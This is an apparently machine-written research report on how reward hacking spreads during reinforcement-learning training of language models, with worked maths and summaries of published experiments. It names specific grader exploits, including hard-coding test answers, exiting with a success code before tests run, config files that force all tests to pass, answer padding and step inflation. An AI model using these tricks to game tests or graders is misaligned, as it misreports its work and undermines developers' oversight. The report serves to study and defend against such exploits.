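# Reward hacking by degrees: when partial credit makes exploits drift rather than spread suddenly

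## Graders, exploits, and two ways a population can change

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task and using an algorithm to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after the initial training on text, mostly to improve their reasoning and programming or to bring their answers closer to what people want. Its best-known failure is reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing better work. For example, a model that should write a working program might learn to write one that passes the tests but is useless for anything else.

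Hacks are often rare at the start of training and common by the end. Population genetics has two standard accounts of how such a change can happen. In one, a single gene variant spreads until nearly every individual has it. In the other, a measurable trait such as height shifts a little each generation, with no one variant responsible. By analogy, hacking might rise suddenly, like the variant, or drift slowly, like the trait. Which happens may depend a good deal on whether the grader gives partial credit.

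### The training loop

A language model assigns a probability to every response it could give to a prompt. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training. The grader scores the rollout, and can be a suite of software tests, a reward model (a second neural network trained to predict human preferences), or a language model that marks against a written rubric.

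At each training step, the policy produces a group of rollouts for a prompt and the grader scores them. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly, making rollouts that scored above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. The updated policy produces the next groups. Algorithms that work this way are called policy gradient methods. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe a model that attempts the same maths problem eight times. The model learns only if some attempts succeed and others fail, because otherwise it has either no success to imitate or no failure to move away from.

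The workhorse among these methods is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a mathematical model. An older method, PPO, needs an extra network about the size of the policy to estimate how well a response ought to do. GRPO uses the group's average for that purpose. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If rollout $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its advantage is

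$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage pushes the response's probability up and a negative one pushes it down. Every token (roughly, every word fragment) of the response gets the same number, a consequence that *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives from first principles. So a program that is half honest work and half cheating gets a single verdict, and that verdict pushes both halves the same way.

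Dividing by $\sigma$ is contentious. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified a bias toward questions where almost every rollout gets the same score, because their $\sigma$ is small and dividing by it gives them extra weight. Its proposed fix, Dr. GRPO, keeps the subtraction and drops the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, makes the stronger claim that GRPO gives the most weight to prompts that are almost decided. That is true of the outlying rollout but not of the group as a whole. A lone success among eight rollouts, the relevant case for a rare exploit, gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each success in an even split. But Bay and Yearick proved that with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the whole update is proportional to $\sigma$, which peaks at the even split. Other things equal, a seven-to-one group produces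 an update about 66% as large as an even group does. Without the division, it would be 44%.

Unanimous groups, which provide no training signal, are common. From recorded solve rates on 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. Partial credit is one of the fixes in *What Broke & Why*. If the grader gives credit for each test a program passes, two failed programs can get different scores, which restores the training signal. Two partial cheats can also get different scores.

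### What the grader pays for

Training maximizes the proxy reward, which is the score the grader gives. The true reward is how well the response does what the developers wanted; papers often call it the gold or ground truth reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) stress in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that even so-called verifiable rewards are proxies. Maths checkers usually look at the final answer, not the steps, and no finite set of tests covers everything a program might do.

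An exploit is a behaviour that raises the proxy reward without raising the true reward. For software repairs, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) defines an exploit more narrowly, as a patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the known correct fix, which a computer can check. In one set of training data for a coding model, 19.4% of 873 attempts passed their tests with a patch that failed on a case described in the original bug report. Neither definition depends on intent, so a careless patch that passes weak tests counts as an exploit just as a deliberate cheat does. This is reasonable here because the grader rewards both equally.

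Researchers also need a measure of how far training has moved the policy. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Writing $\pi_0$ for the starting policy and $\pi$ for the trained one, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is the average logarithm of how many times more probable each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has become, with responses sampled from the trained policy. It is zero if nothing has changed. If cheating responses together had a probability of one in a thousand at the start, and the trained policy produces only those responses in the same relative proportions, then each is a thousand times as probable as before and the divergence is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9.

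Many training set-ups subtract a multiple of this divergence from the objective, which pulls the policy back toward a reference policy, usually the starting one. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. The penalty is useful with a learned reward model, which is only reliable near the kind of responses it was trained on. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* drops the penalty for rule-based checkers because a rule does not become less accurate as the policy moves. That argument is weaker when the rule is flawed. A test suite that accepts wrong programs does so from the first step, and dropping the penalty removes one restraint on the policy moving toward them.

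### A program scored on ten tests

Suppose a model has to write a program, and a grader runs ten tests on it and gives a tenth of the full reward for each pass. Real set-ups can be about this size. The coding experiments in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used GRPO on 1,461 training tasks with at most ten test assertions each. In this example, the model's honest programs currently pass four of the ten tests.

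One cheat is to special-case individual tests, so that the program recognizes a particular test and returns the expected answer without doing the computation. Each test the program handles this way adds a tenth to the proxy reward, up to six tenths, and nothing to the true reward. This is a graded exploit, because a response can use it more or less, and the proxy reward rises with each step. Another cheat interferes with the grading so that all ten tests pass. This is an all-or-nothing exploit, because a response either contains it or does not, and the whole gain comes at once.

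The arithmetic of GRPO on groups of eight rollouts looks like this:

| Group of eight | Proxy rewards | Advantages with division | Advantages without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-casing varies: three rollouts do none, three do one test, one does two, one does three | 0.4 (×3), 0.5 (×3), 0.6, 0.7 | −1, 0, +1, +2 | −0.1, 0, +0.1, +0.2 |
| One rollout passes all ten by the all-or-nothing cheat | 0.4 (×7), 1.0 | −0.38, +2.65 | −0.075, +0.525 |
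| One rollout special-cases a single test | 0.4 (×7), 0.5 | −0.38, +2.65 | −0.0125, +0.0875 |

GRPO assigns the same advantages in the last two groups, although one cheat gained six tenths of the reward and the other only one tenth. When a group has only two distinct scores, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them. Dr. GRPO omits this division, so it would give the bigger cheat six times the advantage. Under GRPO, then, a small gain in reward does not by itself make a lone cheat spread slowly.

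The two exploits differ in how much reward is left to gain after the first cheat. A policy that has learned to special-case one test can earn another tenth by special-casing a second, and another by special-casing a third, but a policy that has learned the all-or-nothing cheat has nothing left to gain. The varied group in the table has a range of scores, so a single training update favours three special-cased tests over two and two over one. Passing a fifth test honestly earns the same tenth, so the score doesn't distinguish it from a special-cased one.

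### Alleles and heights

An allele is one version of a gene. In the simplest case, an individual either carries it or does not. If carriers leave more offspring, the allele spreads slowly at first because there are so few carriers, then quickly once they are a sizeable minority, and levels off when few non-carriers remain. Biologists call this a sweep. Someone who checked the population only occasionally might see almost no change for a long time, then find the allele nearly everywhere at the next check.

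Height, by contrast, varies by degree, because it depends on nutrition and on many genes that each have a small effect. Geneticists call such characteristics quantitative traits. If a farmer keeps seed only from the tallest plants in a field, and part of the difference in height is heritable, the whole distribution of heights shifts slightly upward in the next generation. This can begin in the first generation, since any field has some plants taller than the rest. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) applied the mathematics of quantitative traits to image generators whose developers repeatedly fine-tune them on selected samples of their own output.

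The two pictures are compatible, since differences in height also come from alleles, but from very many of them with small effects. Which picture fits better depends mostly on how much of the difference in success a single variant accounts for. In the ten-test example, the all-or-nothing cheat accounts for six tenths of the reward by itself, so it resembles a single allele with a large effect. The number of special-cased tests is more like height, although it has only seven possible values, and the comparison is useful only if rollouts already differ in that number.

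### Reading a policy as a population

Either picture carries over to training if we treat rollouts as individuals, the proxy reward as fitness and the policy as the population's distribution. In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) studied learners that choose among a fixed set of actions. They compared the policy gradient update with the replicator dynamic, the standard rule in evolutionary game theory, under which a type's share grows or shrinks according to how far its fitness is above or below the average. They found that the two updates have the same form, and concluded that a single learner can be viewed as an evolving population of individuals that never learn. The replicator equation began as a model of allele frequencies, and *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) credits earlier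 work by Börgers and Sarin, and by Sato and Crutchfield, with extending it to reinforcement learning. For GRPO specifically, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives "pure selection" when the grader makes no random errors.

The match is not exact, because Bouteiller and colleagues found the replicator form in the update to the policy's parameters, while in biology it governs the proportions themselves. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that the true replicator equation follows from the natural gradient, a variant that corrects for how parameters translate into probabilities. Ordinary gradient ascent gives a "warped" version. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) therefore treats the equation as an idealization, chosen because it is easy to solve.

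A bigger departure is probably that rollouts, unlike separate organisms, all come from one set of parameters, so making one response more likely also changes the probability of similar ones. Shang and colleagues make this explicit for a simplified policy, where the change in a response's score inside the model has one part due to its own reward and another due to every other response, weighted by similarity. Rewarding a response for special-casing the third test could therefore make special-casing the seventh more likely before any rollout has tried it.

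*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) is the closest published work on the trait side. It treats prompt–response pairs as members of a population and applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that accounts for changes in the average of any measured trait. In one experiment, a small model was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic with a user's hint in the prompt, and only correct answers were rewarded. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. When they were right 25% of the time or less, changing the hint had almost no effect. The equation's running total came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

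That is good evidence that trait averages can be tracked through GRPO training, but it does not favour slow drift over a sweep, because the Price equation holds for any redistribution of a population, abrupt or gradual. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls the equation foundational "albeit tautological". Soubki and colleagues likewise present it as a way to account for change, not to forecast it. They also distinguish their subject from reward hacking, since the reward need not target the traits they follow. With a graded exploit, the grader does give more reward for more of the trait. No published work appears to model reward hacks as quantitative traits, so this report's treatment of graded exploits combines published work from the two fields, and the connections between them are the report's own.

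It is still unclear whether hacking rises smoothly or suddenly, and what decides this. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured the timing in 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes. They tracked the hack rate, the share of rollouts that hack at a given step, and defined onset as the first step at which it reaches one half. A higher hack rate before training did not reliably bring an earlier onset, and onset varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. Their simulator sorts every rollout as correct, hacking or other. These categories don't record how many tests a program special-cases, whether two out of ten or six.

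## An exploit as a discrete variant that takes over

In the ten-test example, one cheat interferes with the grading and passes every test. Let $p$ be the probability that a rollout contains such an exploit, and let $s$ be its reward advantage, the extra proxy reward it earns over an honest rollout. In the example, $s$ was 0.6. If all honest rollouts score the same, we can use $p$, $s$ and the algorithm's update rule to work out how the exploit spreads and how long it stays rare.

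### The replicator curve

In the replicator dynamic, as Bouteiller and colleagues state it, a type's share changes at a rate equal to the share itself times the gap between the type's fitness and the population's average. Here the average reward is $sp$ above the honest score, so the exploit is $s(1-p)$ above the average, and

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = s\,p(1-p)$$

While the exploit is rare, $1-p$ is close to 1 and $p$ grows exponentially at rate $s$. Growth is fastest at one half and tails off as honest rollouts run out, which gives the S-shaped curve of an allele's sweep. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise in a straight line with slope $s$. Starting from $p_0$, the exploit therefore reaches half of all rollouts after a time

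$$T = \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} \approx \frac{\ln(1/p_0)}{s}$$

Rarity gives little protection under this rule. An exploit that starts at one in a million takes only twice as long to take over as one that starts at one in a thousand, and doubling its reward advantage would cancel that difference. The learning rate sets the unit of time, so the formula gives relative times but not the number of training steps.

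Some idealized algorithms follow this curve. A simple policy gives each option its own raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. For such a policy, the natural policy gradient produces the same policies as a standard step-by-step version of the replicator dynamic, according to *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019). *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar connection for a version of PPO in which each update is vanishingly small and finds the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the previous policy. Real training takes noisy gradient steps, so a rare exploit may stay rare for much longer.

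### What ordinary gradients do to a rare exploit

Consider a policy with a single logit $\theta$, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Changing $\theta$ changes $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)$. The average reward is the honest score plus $sp$, so its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $s\,p(1-p)$. Plain gradient ascent moves $\theta$ at that speed, and $p$ then moves at $p(1-p)$ times that speed:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = s\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

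The factor $p(1-p)$ appears twice because a rare behaviour contributes little to the average reward, which makes the gradient small, and because a given change in the logit hardly changes the probability when $p$ is low. The natural gradient divides out one of the two factors and so gives the replicator equation. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, derived the same squared form for learners who choose between cooperating and defecting. Their version has an extra factor of 2 because their policy has two logits, which move in opposite directions.

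GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With only two possible scores, a distance $s$ apart, the standard deviation is $s\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = [p(1-p)]^{1.5}$$

and $s$ has cancelled, just as the size of the gain did for the lone cheats in the ten-test example. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, arrived at the key step from the objective. With pass/fail rewards and very large groups, they showed, GRPO climbs $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, exactly the factor that the division contributes. Dividing by the variance instead would come close to climbing the log-odds, which in the one-logit policy brings back the replicator's $p(1-p)$.

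The advantages of individual rollouts explain the odd exponent. Mroueh (2025) calculated in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that a success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, or about 32 when one rollout in a thousand succeeds. Because so few rollouts get that advantage, the total push on the logit is only about 0.03, but this is still some thirty times the push of the plain gradient.

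Integrating each equation gives its waiting time. The last three columns of this table are this report's own calculation for an exploit that starts at 0.1%.

| Update rule | Wait until half, for small $p_0$ | Wait compared with a 1% start | Part of the wait spent below 1% | Time from 10% to 90%, compared with the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator (natural gradient) | $\ln(1/p_0)/s$ | 1.5 times | 33% | 64% |
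| Gradient divided by standard deviation | $2/\sqrt{p_0}$ | 3.2 times | 69% | 17% |
| Plain gradient | $1/(s\,p_0)$ | 9.4 times | 89% | 2.6% |

All three curves are smooth, but they would look very different on a training chart. Under the replicator, the exploit takes almost two thirds as long to go from 10% to 90% as it took to reach 50%. Under the plain gradient, the same exploit stays near zero for most of the run and then rises sharply.

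The middle row overstates how quickly GRPO finds rare exploits, because it assumes very large groups. If an exploit occurs once in a thousand rollouts, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight would contain it. Those that do nearly always contain only one copy, whose advantage is 2.65 however rare the exploit is. The average push is then proportional to $p$ rather than its square root, and the wait grows as $1/p_0$ again. Dividing by the group's standard deviation still helps such an exploit, multiplying a lone success's advantage by nearly 3 in a group of eight and by up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128, according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

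The cancellation of $s$ is fragile too, because it requires the exploit to be the only source of variation in the scores. Suppose honest scores already vary with variance $v$, and the exploit adds $s$. In a large group the standard deviation becomes $\sqrt{v + s^2p(1-p)}$, and $v$ dominates when the exploit is rare. The equation then reduces to the plain-gradient form, with $s$ measured in honest standard deviations. For example, if honest scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a cheat worth 0.6 stays in this regime until it appears in about one rollout in nine. So when honest attempts already earn different scores, the exploit's speed depends on the size of its gain, and noisier honest scores slow it down.

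A KL penalty of typical strength probably would not stop the spread. Mroueh analysed an idealized GRPO that solves each round exactly, with pass/fail rewards and a penalty of strength $\beta$. By his formula, the log-odds of success end every round at least $2/\beta$ above their starting value. With the coefficient of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, they rise by at least 50, which is enough to make an exploit dominant even if its initial probability was one in a billion billion.

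Rarity can matter more when several exploits compete. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) includes a small experiment with three options, in which the best starts with a probability of 1%, the second best with 5% and the worst with 94%. Under the plain gradient, the policy first moved toward the second-best option and took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. When the starting probabilities of the best and second-best options were swapped, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations. A later survey, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), describes the general problem that softmax gradients are slow whenever the best option has a probability near zero. By the same reasoning, a common exploit with a modest reward could delay the spread of a rarer one with a higher reward.

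### Hacks that earn no more than correct answers

In the cases so far, the exploit earned more than honest work. Often the two earn the same, since a program that fools the tests and one that solves the problem both get full marks. Under the replicator dynamic, two equally rewarded types both gain on the types that fail, and the ratio between the two stays constant. Under the plain gradient, that ratio changes. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* proves that, of two equally rewarded components, the one that starts out more common keeps increasing its lead.

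Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied this competition for policies in general. Their grader either accepts or rejects, and it never rejects a correct response. They sort responses into correct ones ($G$), hacks that the grader accepts ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). Let $a$ be the probability of acceptance and $q$ the hacked share, the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks. Under exact gradient ascent, the log-odds of the hacked share, $z = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, change at the rate

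$$\frac{dz}{dt} = a(1-a)\Big[(v_H - v_G)\cdot(v_G - v_N) + q\,\|v_H - v_G\|^2\Big]$$

Each $v$ is the gradient of a group's log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the group more probable fastest.

Moya and colleagues call the product on the left of the bracket "correctness-to-hack leakage". It is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones. For example, if a coding model learns to pay closer attention to the examples in a prompt, this would help it solve the problem but might help it even more to copy the expected outputs. The remaining term, hack bias, arises because hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses. It is never negative and, all else equal, it grows with that share.

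The hacked share rises exactly when the bracket is positive. With one logit per group, the simplest case, leakage is −1 and the hack bias is $2q$, so hacks gain on correct answers only once they are the more common of the two. But a neural network can have positive leakage, which lets even a very rare hack gain.

Correctness can improve even as the hacked share $q$ grows, because acceptance $a$ is rising too. It falls when the shift toward hacks outweighs the gain in acceptance, that is, when $a\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\frac{da}{dt}$. In simulations with simple one-shot choices, correctness kept improving when hacks began as 10% of accepted responses. It improved and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell throughout when they began as half.

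Moya and colleagues also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were right. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on demonstrations, of which 30% were correct, 30% were hacks and 40% were failures. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With one logit per group, an even split between hacks and correct answers would have stayed even, so the shift to hacks was probably due to leakage, since copying a hint is easier than applying the rules. Because hacks were common from the start, the experiment doesn't show how long a rare hack would take to spread.

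Moya and colleagues proved that a monitor with access to everything recorded during training, including the grader's verdicts, but with no other information about correctness, cannot tell a run with hacks from one without. Outside checks helped, and when they audited a quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of test answers were correct.

### A planted keyword

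The most direct test of waiting times comes from Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a post by Jessica Li for a company that runs a hosted training service. The experiments planted an exploit on purpose. A model wrote short texts, and the grader combined a visible score for the task with a hidden bonus if the text contained a particular word:

$$\text{reward} = (1-w)\times\text{visible score} + w\times\text{hidden bonus}$$

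The prompt did not mention the bonus. A word is either present or absent, so the exploit is all-or-nothing and it is clear when it has occurred. Its reward advantage is $w$ minus any reward lost on the visible task by including the word. Almost all runs trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, for 100 steps with 128 rollouts per step. One run cost $0.64 and took half an hour.

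Prime Intellect varied the starting frequency by asking for a story about an ancient forest and rewarding a different word in each run. The first three columns below give the results. The last three give this report's own predictions from each update rule, with each rule's speed set to match the 18 steps for "midnight".

| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Steps to 50% | Replicator | Divided by standard deviation, large groups | Plain gradient |
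|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 28 | 58 | 165 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 | 41 | 83 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 | 33 | 56 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 7 | 4 |

A sixth word, "whisper", was already in 84% of stories at the start. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% at step 100 and was still climbing, so it would probably have passed 50% soon afterwards.

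No single rule fits the whole table. The replicator predicts the waits well for the two more common words, and Prime Intellect likewise reports that above about 1%, each doubling of the starting frequency shortens the wait by three to five steps. For the rarer words, the replicator predicts waits that are much too short. From "midnight" down the table, the wait grows faster than the square-root rule predicts but more slowly than the plain gradient predicts. A trainer that divides by the standard deviation would produce growth between those two predictions if the groups were small or the visible scores varied, but Prime Intellect did not report whether its trainer does this.

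Prime Intellect attributes the long waits below 1% to an early search phase. The arithmetic supports this. At a frequency of 0.16%, only about one in every five or six batches of 128 would contain the word, and the model could learn nothing about it from the others.

Five words are too few to support much more than this. The starting frequencies all look like counts out of 640 stories, which would mean "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. A single appearance in 640 is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The words also differ in more than rarity. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the stories themselves, making "iron" 20 percentage points more common and "seven" 12 points more common. Rewarding "copper" caused almost no such changes, because the word fits easily into a forest story. Some of the extra wait for "Tuesday" may have been the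 time it took to find a different kind of story that the word fit.

Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows hacks down but that no level of rarity rules them out. The results support this for exploits as rare as about one response in 600. Whether it holds in practice for much rarer exploits depends on the update rule. If the wait grows as $\ln(1/p_0)$, an exploit at one in a million takes only about twice as long as "Tuesday". If it grows as $1/p_0$, the exploit would take well over a thousand times as long, and most training runs would end first.

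### The honest task also sets the pace

In another set of runs, Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the hidden bonus for the word "silver" the same and changed only how it scored the visible task. The prompts came with a list of checks, such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences.

| Visible scoring | Visible score during training | Steps until half the texts contain the word |
|---|---|---|
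| Every check must pass | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | rises from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The hack appeared 20 steps later when the grader averaged the checks than when it required all of them to pass, so partial credit for honest work delayed an all-or-nothing exploit. Prime Intellect explains this as a competition between gradients. Each rollout carries very little information, and while the visible score can still improve, it accounts for most of the update. When the visible score is stuck at the bottom or already at the top, only the hidden bonus is left to learn.

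Division by the standard deviation, if the trainer used it, would produce the same pattern. A visible score that varies between rollouts adds to the standard deviation and so shrinks the hidden bonus's advantage, while one that is the same for every rollout leaves that advantage at full size. The three scorings with a flat visible score had the three earliest takeovers. Either way, the runs support Deng and colleagues' finding that the starting hack rate alone does not determine the onset.

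Attempts to discourage the hack sometimes strengthened it or sped it up. One extra rule banned the letter "v", so a response containing "silver" could no longer get a perfect visible score. The ban also limited how well the model could do without the hack, and the hack became stronger. Telling the model not to write about metals moved the takeover from step 64 to step 41, possibly because mentioning metals made the model more likely to write about them. In a three-billion-parameter model, the same instruction moved the takeover from step 66 to step 53.

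Prime Intellect also tracked how much the hidden bonus varied within each group of rollouts. The variance stayed near zero while "silver" was rare, rose as the word spread from almost no texts to half of them over about 20 steps, and collapsed once nearly every text contained it. In every run where the hack took over, the variance peaked within two steps of the takeover, when 34% to 58% of texts contained "silver".

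This follows from the variance of a yes-or-no reward, $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at one half. When $p$ is 34%, the variance is already 90% of its maximum, so some scatter around the midpoint is expected. All three update rules also make $p$ rise fastest at one half. The peak is therefore a good marker of a takeover in progress but a poor early warning, because about half of the rollouts are already hacking when it arrives.

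In all of these runs, a text earned either the full bonus or none of it. Prime Intellect lists continuous hacks as future work, and no published follow-up appears to have tested them.

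## What makes an exploit a matter of degree

Partial credit ought to let an exploit grow gradually. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, compares a pass-or-fail reward to a cliff with flat ground above and below it, and partial credit to a ramp on which every step toward the right answer scores a little more. Verma warns that a model may also score higher without getting more answers right. Whether an exploit drifts upward depends on the exploit and the policy as well as the grader, and partial credit describes only the grader.

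### Three conditions

The phrase "a matter of degree" covers three things that do not always occur together. The first is graded scoring, where the grader gives many different scores instead of only pass or fail. The second is a behaviour with degrees, meaning that a response can contain more or less of the exploit. The third is a reachable path from what the policy does now to more of the exploit, made up of small changes that each raise the proxy reward and are each common enough to turn up among the rollouts.

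Hacking shifts gradually, as height does in a population, only when all three conditions hold. Under pass-or-fail scoring, rollouts that use the exploit a little usually score the same as those that use it somewhat more, so the update favours neither. If the behaviour has no degrees, only its frequency can change, and the exploit spreads like a single allele. Without a reachable path, no difference between the rollouts earns more reward, so the average doesn't change until a rollout makes the whole jump by luck.

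This three-part definition is this report's own. Applied to particular exploits, it gives mixed results:

| Exploit and grader | Graded scoring | Degrees | Reachable path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-casing tests one by one; reward is the share of tests passed | yes | yes | yes |
| Special-casing tests one by one; every test must pass | no | yes | no |
| One cheat that passes every test; reward is the share of tests passed | yes | no | no |
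| Padding an answer; reward model | yes | yes | while longer answers score higher |
| Giving half of a two-part rubric item | across the rubric, not within the item | across the rubric, not within the item | if half-answers are common |
| Splitting a solution into more steps; reward includes the share of correct steps | yes | yes | if the grader marks some step wrong |

### Cheating on tests

Special-casing fits the trait picture best. When a grader gives credit for each test passed, a program that special-cases three tests scores a little higher than one that special-cases two and differs from it only slightly. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026) uses such a grader, with a reward equal to the share of hidden tests a program passes. After a failed attempt, the model sees one public test that the program failed. Even with partial credit, special-casing that test would raise the reward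 only if the hidden tests include it.

The same grader can also face exploits that have no degrees. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* describes a program that exits with a success code before any test has checked its answer. Another cheat adds a configuration file that makes the testing tool report every test as passed. Either one raises a program's score from four tenths to full marks in one step, and an incomplete exit command earns no extra credit. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, includes a less obvious case. Its agents can hard-code answers to individual tests or submit a program that looks up the answers in the file of test cases. Both cheats return stored answers, but hard-coding can spread one test at a time, while the lookup covers every visible test at once.

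Some developers avoid graded scoring. Agentica and Together AI trained DeepCoder, a coding model with 14 billion parameters, using a reward that is positive only if a program passes all the sampled tests. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, this prevents tricks such as printing memorized answers to public tests. The ten-test example shows why it might help. A program that legitimately passes four tests would need special cases for all six others to earn a positive reward. If each special case had an independent one-in-ten chance of appearing, about half of all rollouts would contain at least one, but only one in a million would contain all six. The exit command would still work just as well under all-or-nothing scoring.

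### Padding, flattery and half-answers

Reward models and rubric graders are open to softer exploits. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity among them. Verbosity meets the three conditions most easily, because any batch already contains longer and shorter answers and one more sentence is a small change. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using rubrics whose items mostly rewarded answers for containing particular content. The model's average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and longer answers tended to satisfy more of those items. This is a correlation, and some of the added text may have been useful. If a grader marked down very long answers, added length would stop raising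 the score at that point.

Flattery is harder to classify because it can be mild or lavish, but a grader might respond only to an outright compliment. A stock sentence of self-praise, such as a claim that the answer is complete and accurate, is more like the planted keyword than like height.

Whether a rubric exploit is a matter of degree also depends on whether one looks at a single item or the whole rubric. In the set-up that Mahmoud and colleagues used, each item passes or fails, and the reward is the weighted share of items passed. One item requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood. Suppose the grader passes an answer that gives the rise but not the consequence, a kind of error that was common in their runs. Within that item the exploit has no degrees, because the half-answer already earns full credit.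 But if the rubric has twenty equally weighted items, the number of half-answered items can rise one at a time, each adding 0.05 to the reward, much as many alleles each make a small difference to height.

### Step inflation

The clearest published example of a graded exploit may be one from mathematics. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model with a process reward model, a grader that judges each step of a solution as well as the final answer. One of their rewards, for correctly formatted solutions, was

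$$R = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $n$ is the number of steps, $k$ the number the grader marks correct, and $y$ is 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. The model learned to break simple operations into many small steps, which Rahman and colleagues call step inflation. The average number of steps and the training reward rose steadily together. In one example, a solution took 19 steps at training step 80 and 39 at training step 270, with additions spread over several intermediate calculations. This reward also gave the worst test accuracy of the methods they compared for using step-level judgments.

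Each extra correct step earns little. If $m$ of the $n$ steps are wrong, the share of correct steps is $1 - m/n$, and adding one correct step raises it by $m/(n(n+1))$. With one wrong step out of 19, that raises the reward by about 0.001. Going from 19 steps to 39 adds only 0.011. If every step is already correct, splitting them earns nothing.

GRPO can amplify this tiny gain. Suppose the grader rejects all sixteen solutions in a group, and each has one wrong step, but half have 19 steps and half have 20. Since nothing else varies, dividing by the standard deviation gives the shorter solutions an advantage of −1 and the longer ones +1. In a group where the grader accepts half of the answers, the same extra step would change a solution's advantage by only about 0.003. By this report's own reasoning, most of the pressure toward longer solutions would therefore come from problems that the model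 consistently fails. The grader may be another cause. With a different reward, Rahman and colleagues found that their grader struggled with long solutions and marked few of the steps as wrong.

The opposite trend also occurred. One reward divided the credit for each step by the number of steps, so ten correct steps earned a tenth each, while a single correct step earned the full amount. The model's solutions shrank to one step. The number of steps therefore rose or fell depending on which the reward favoured.

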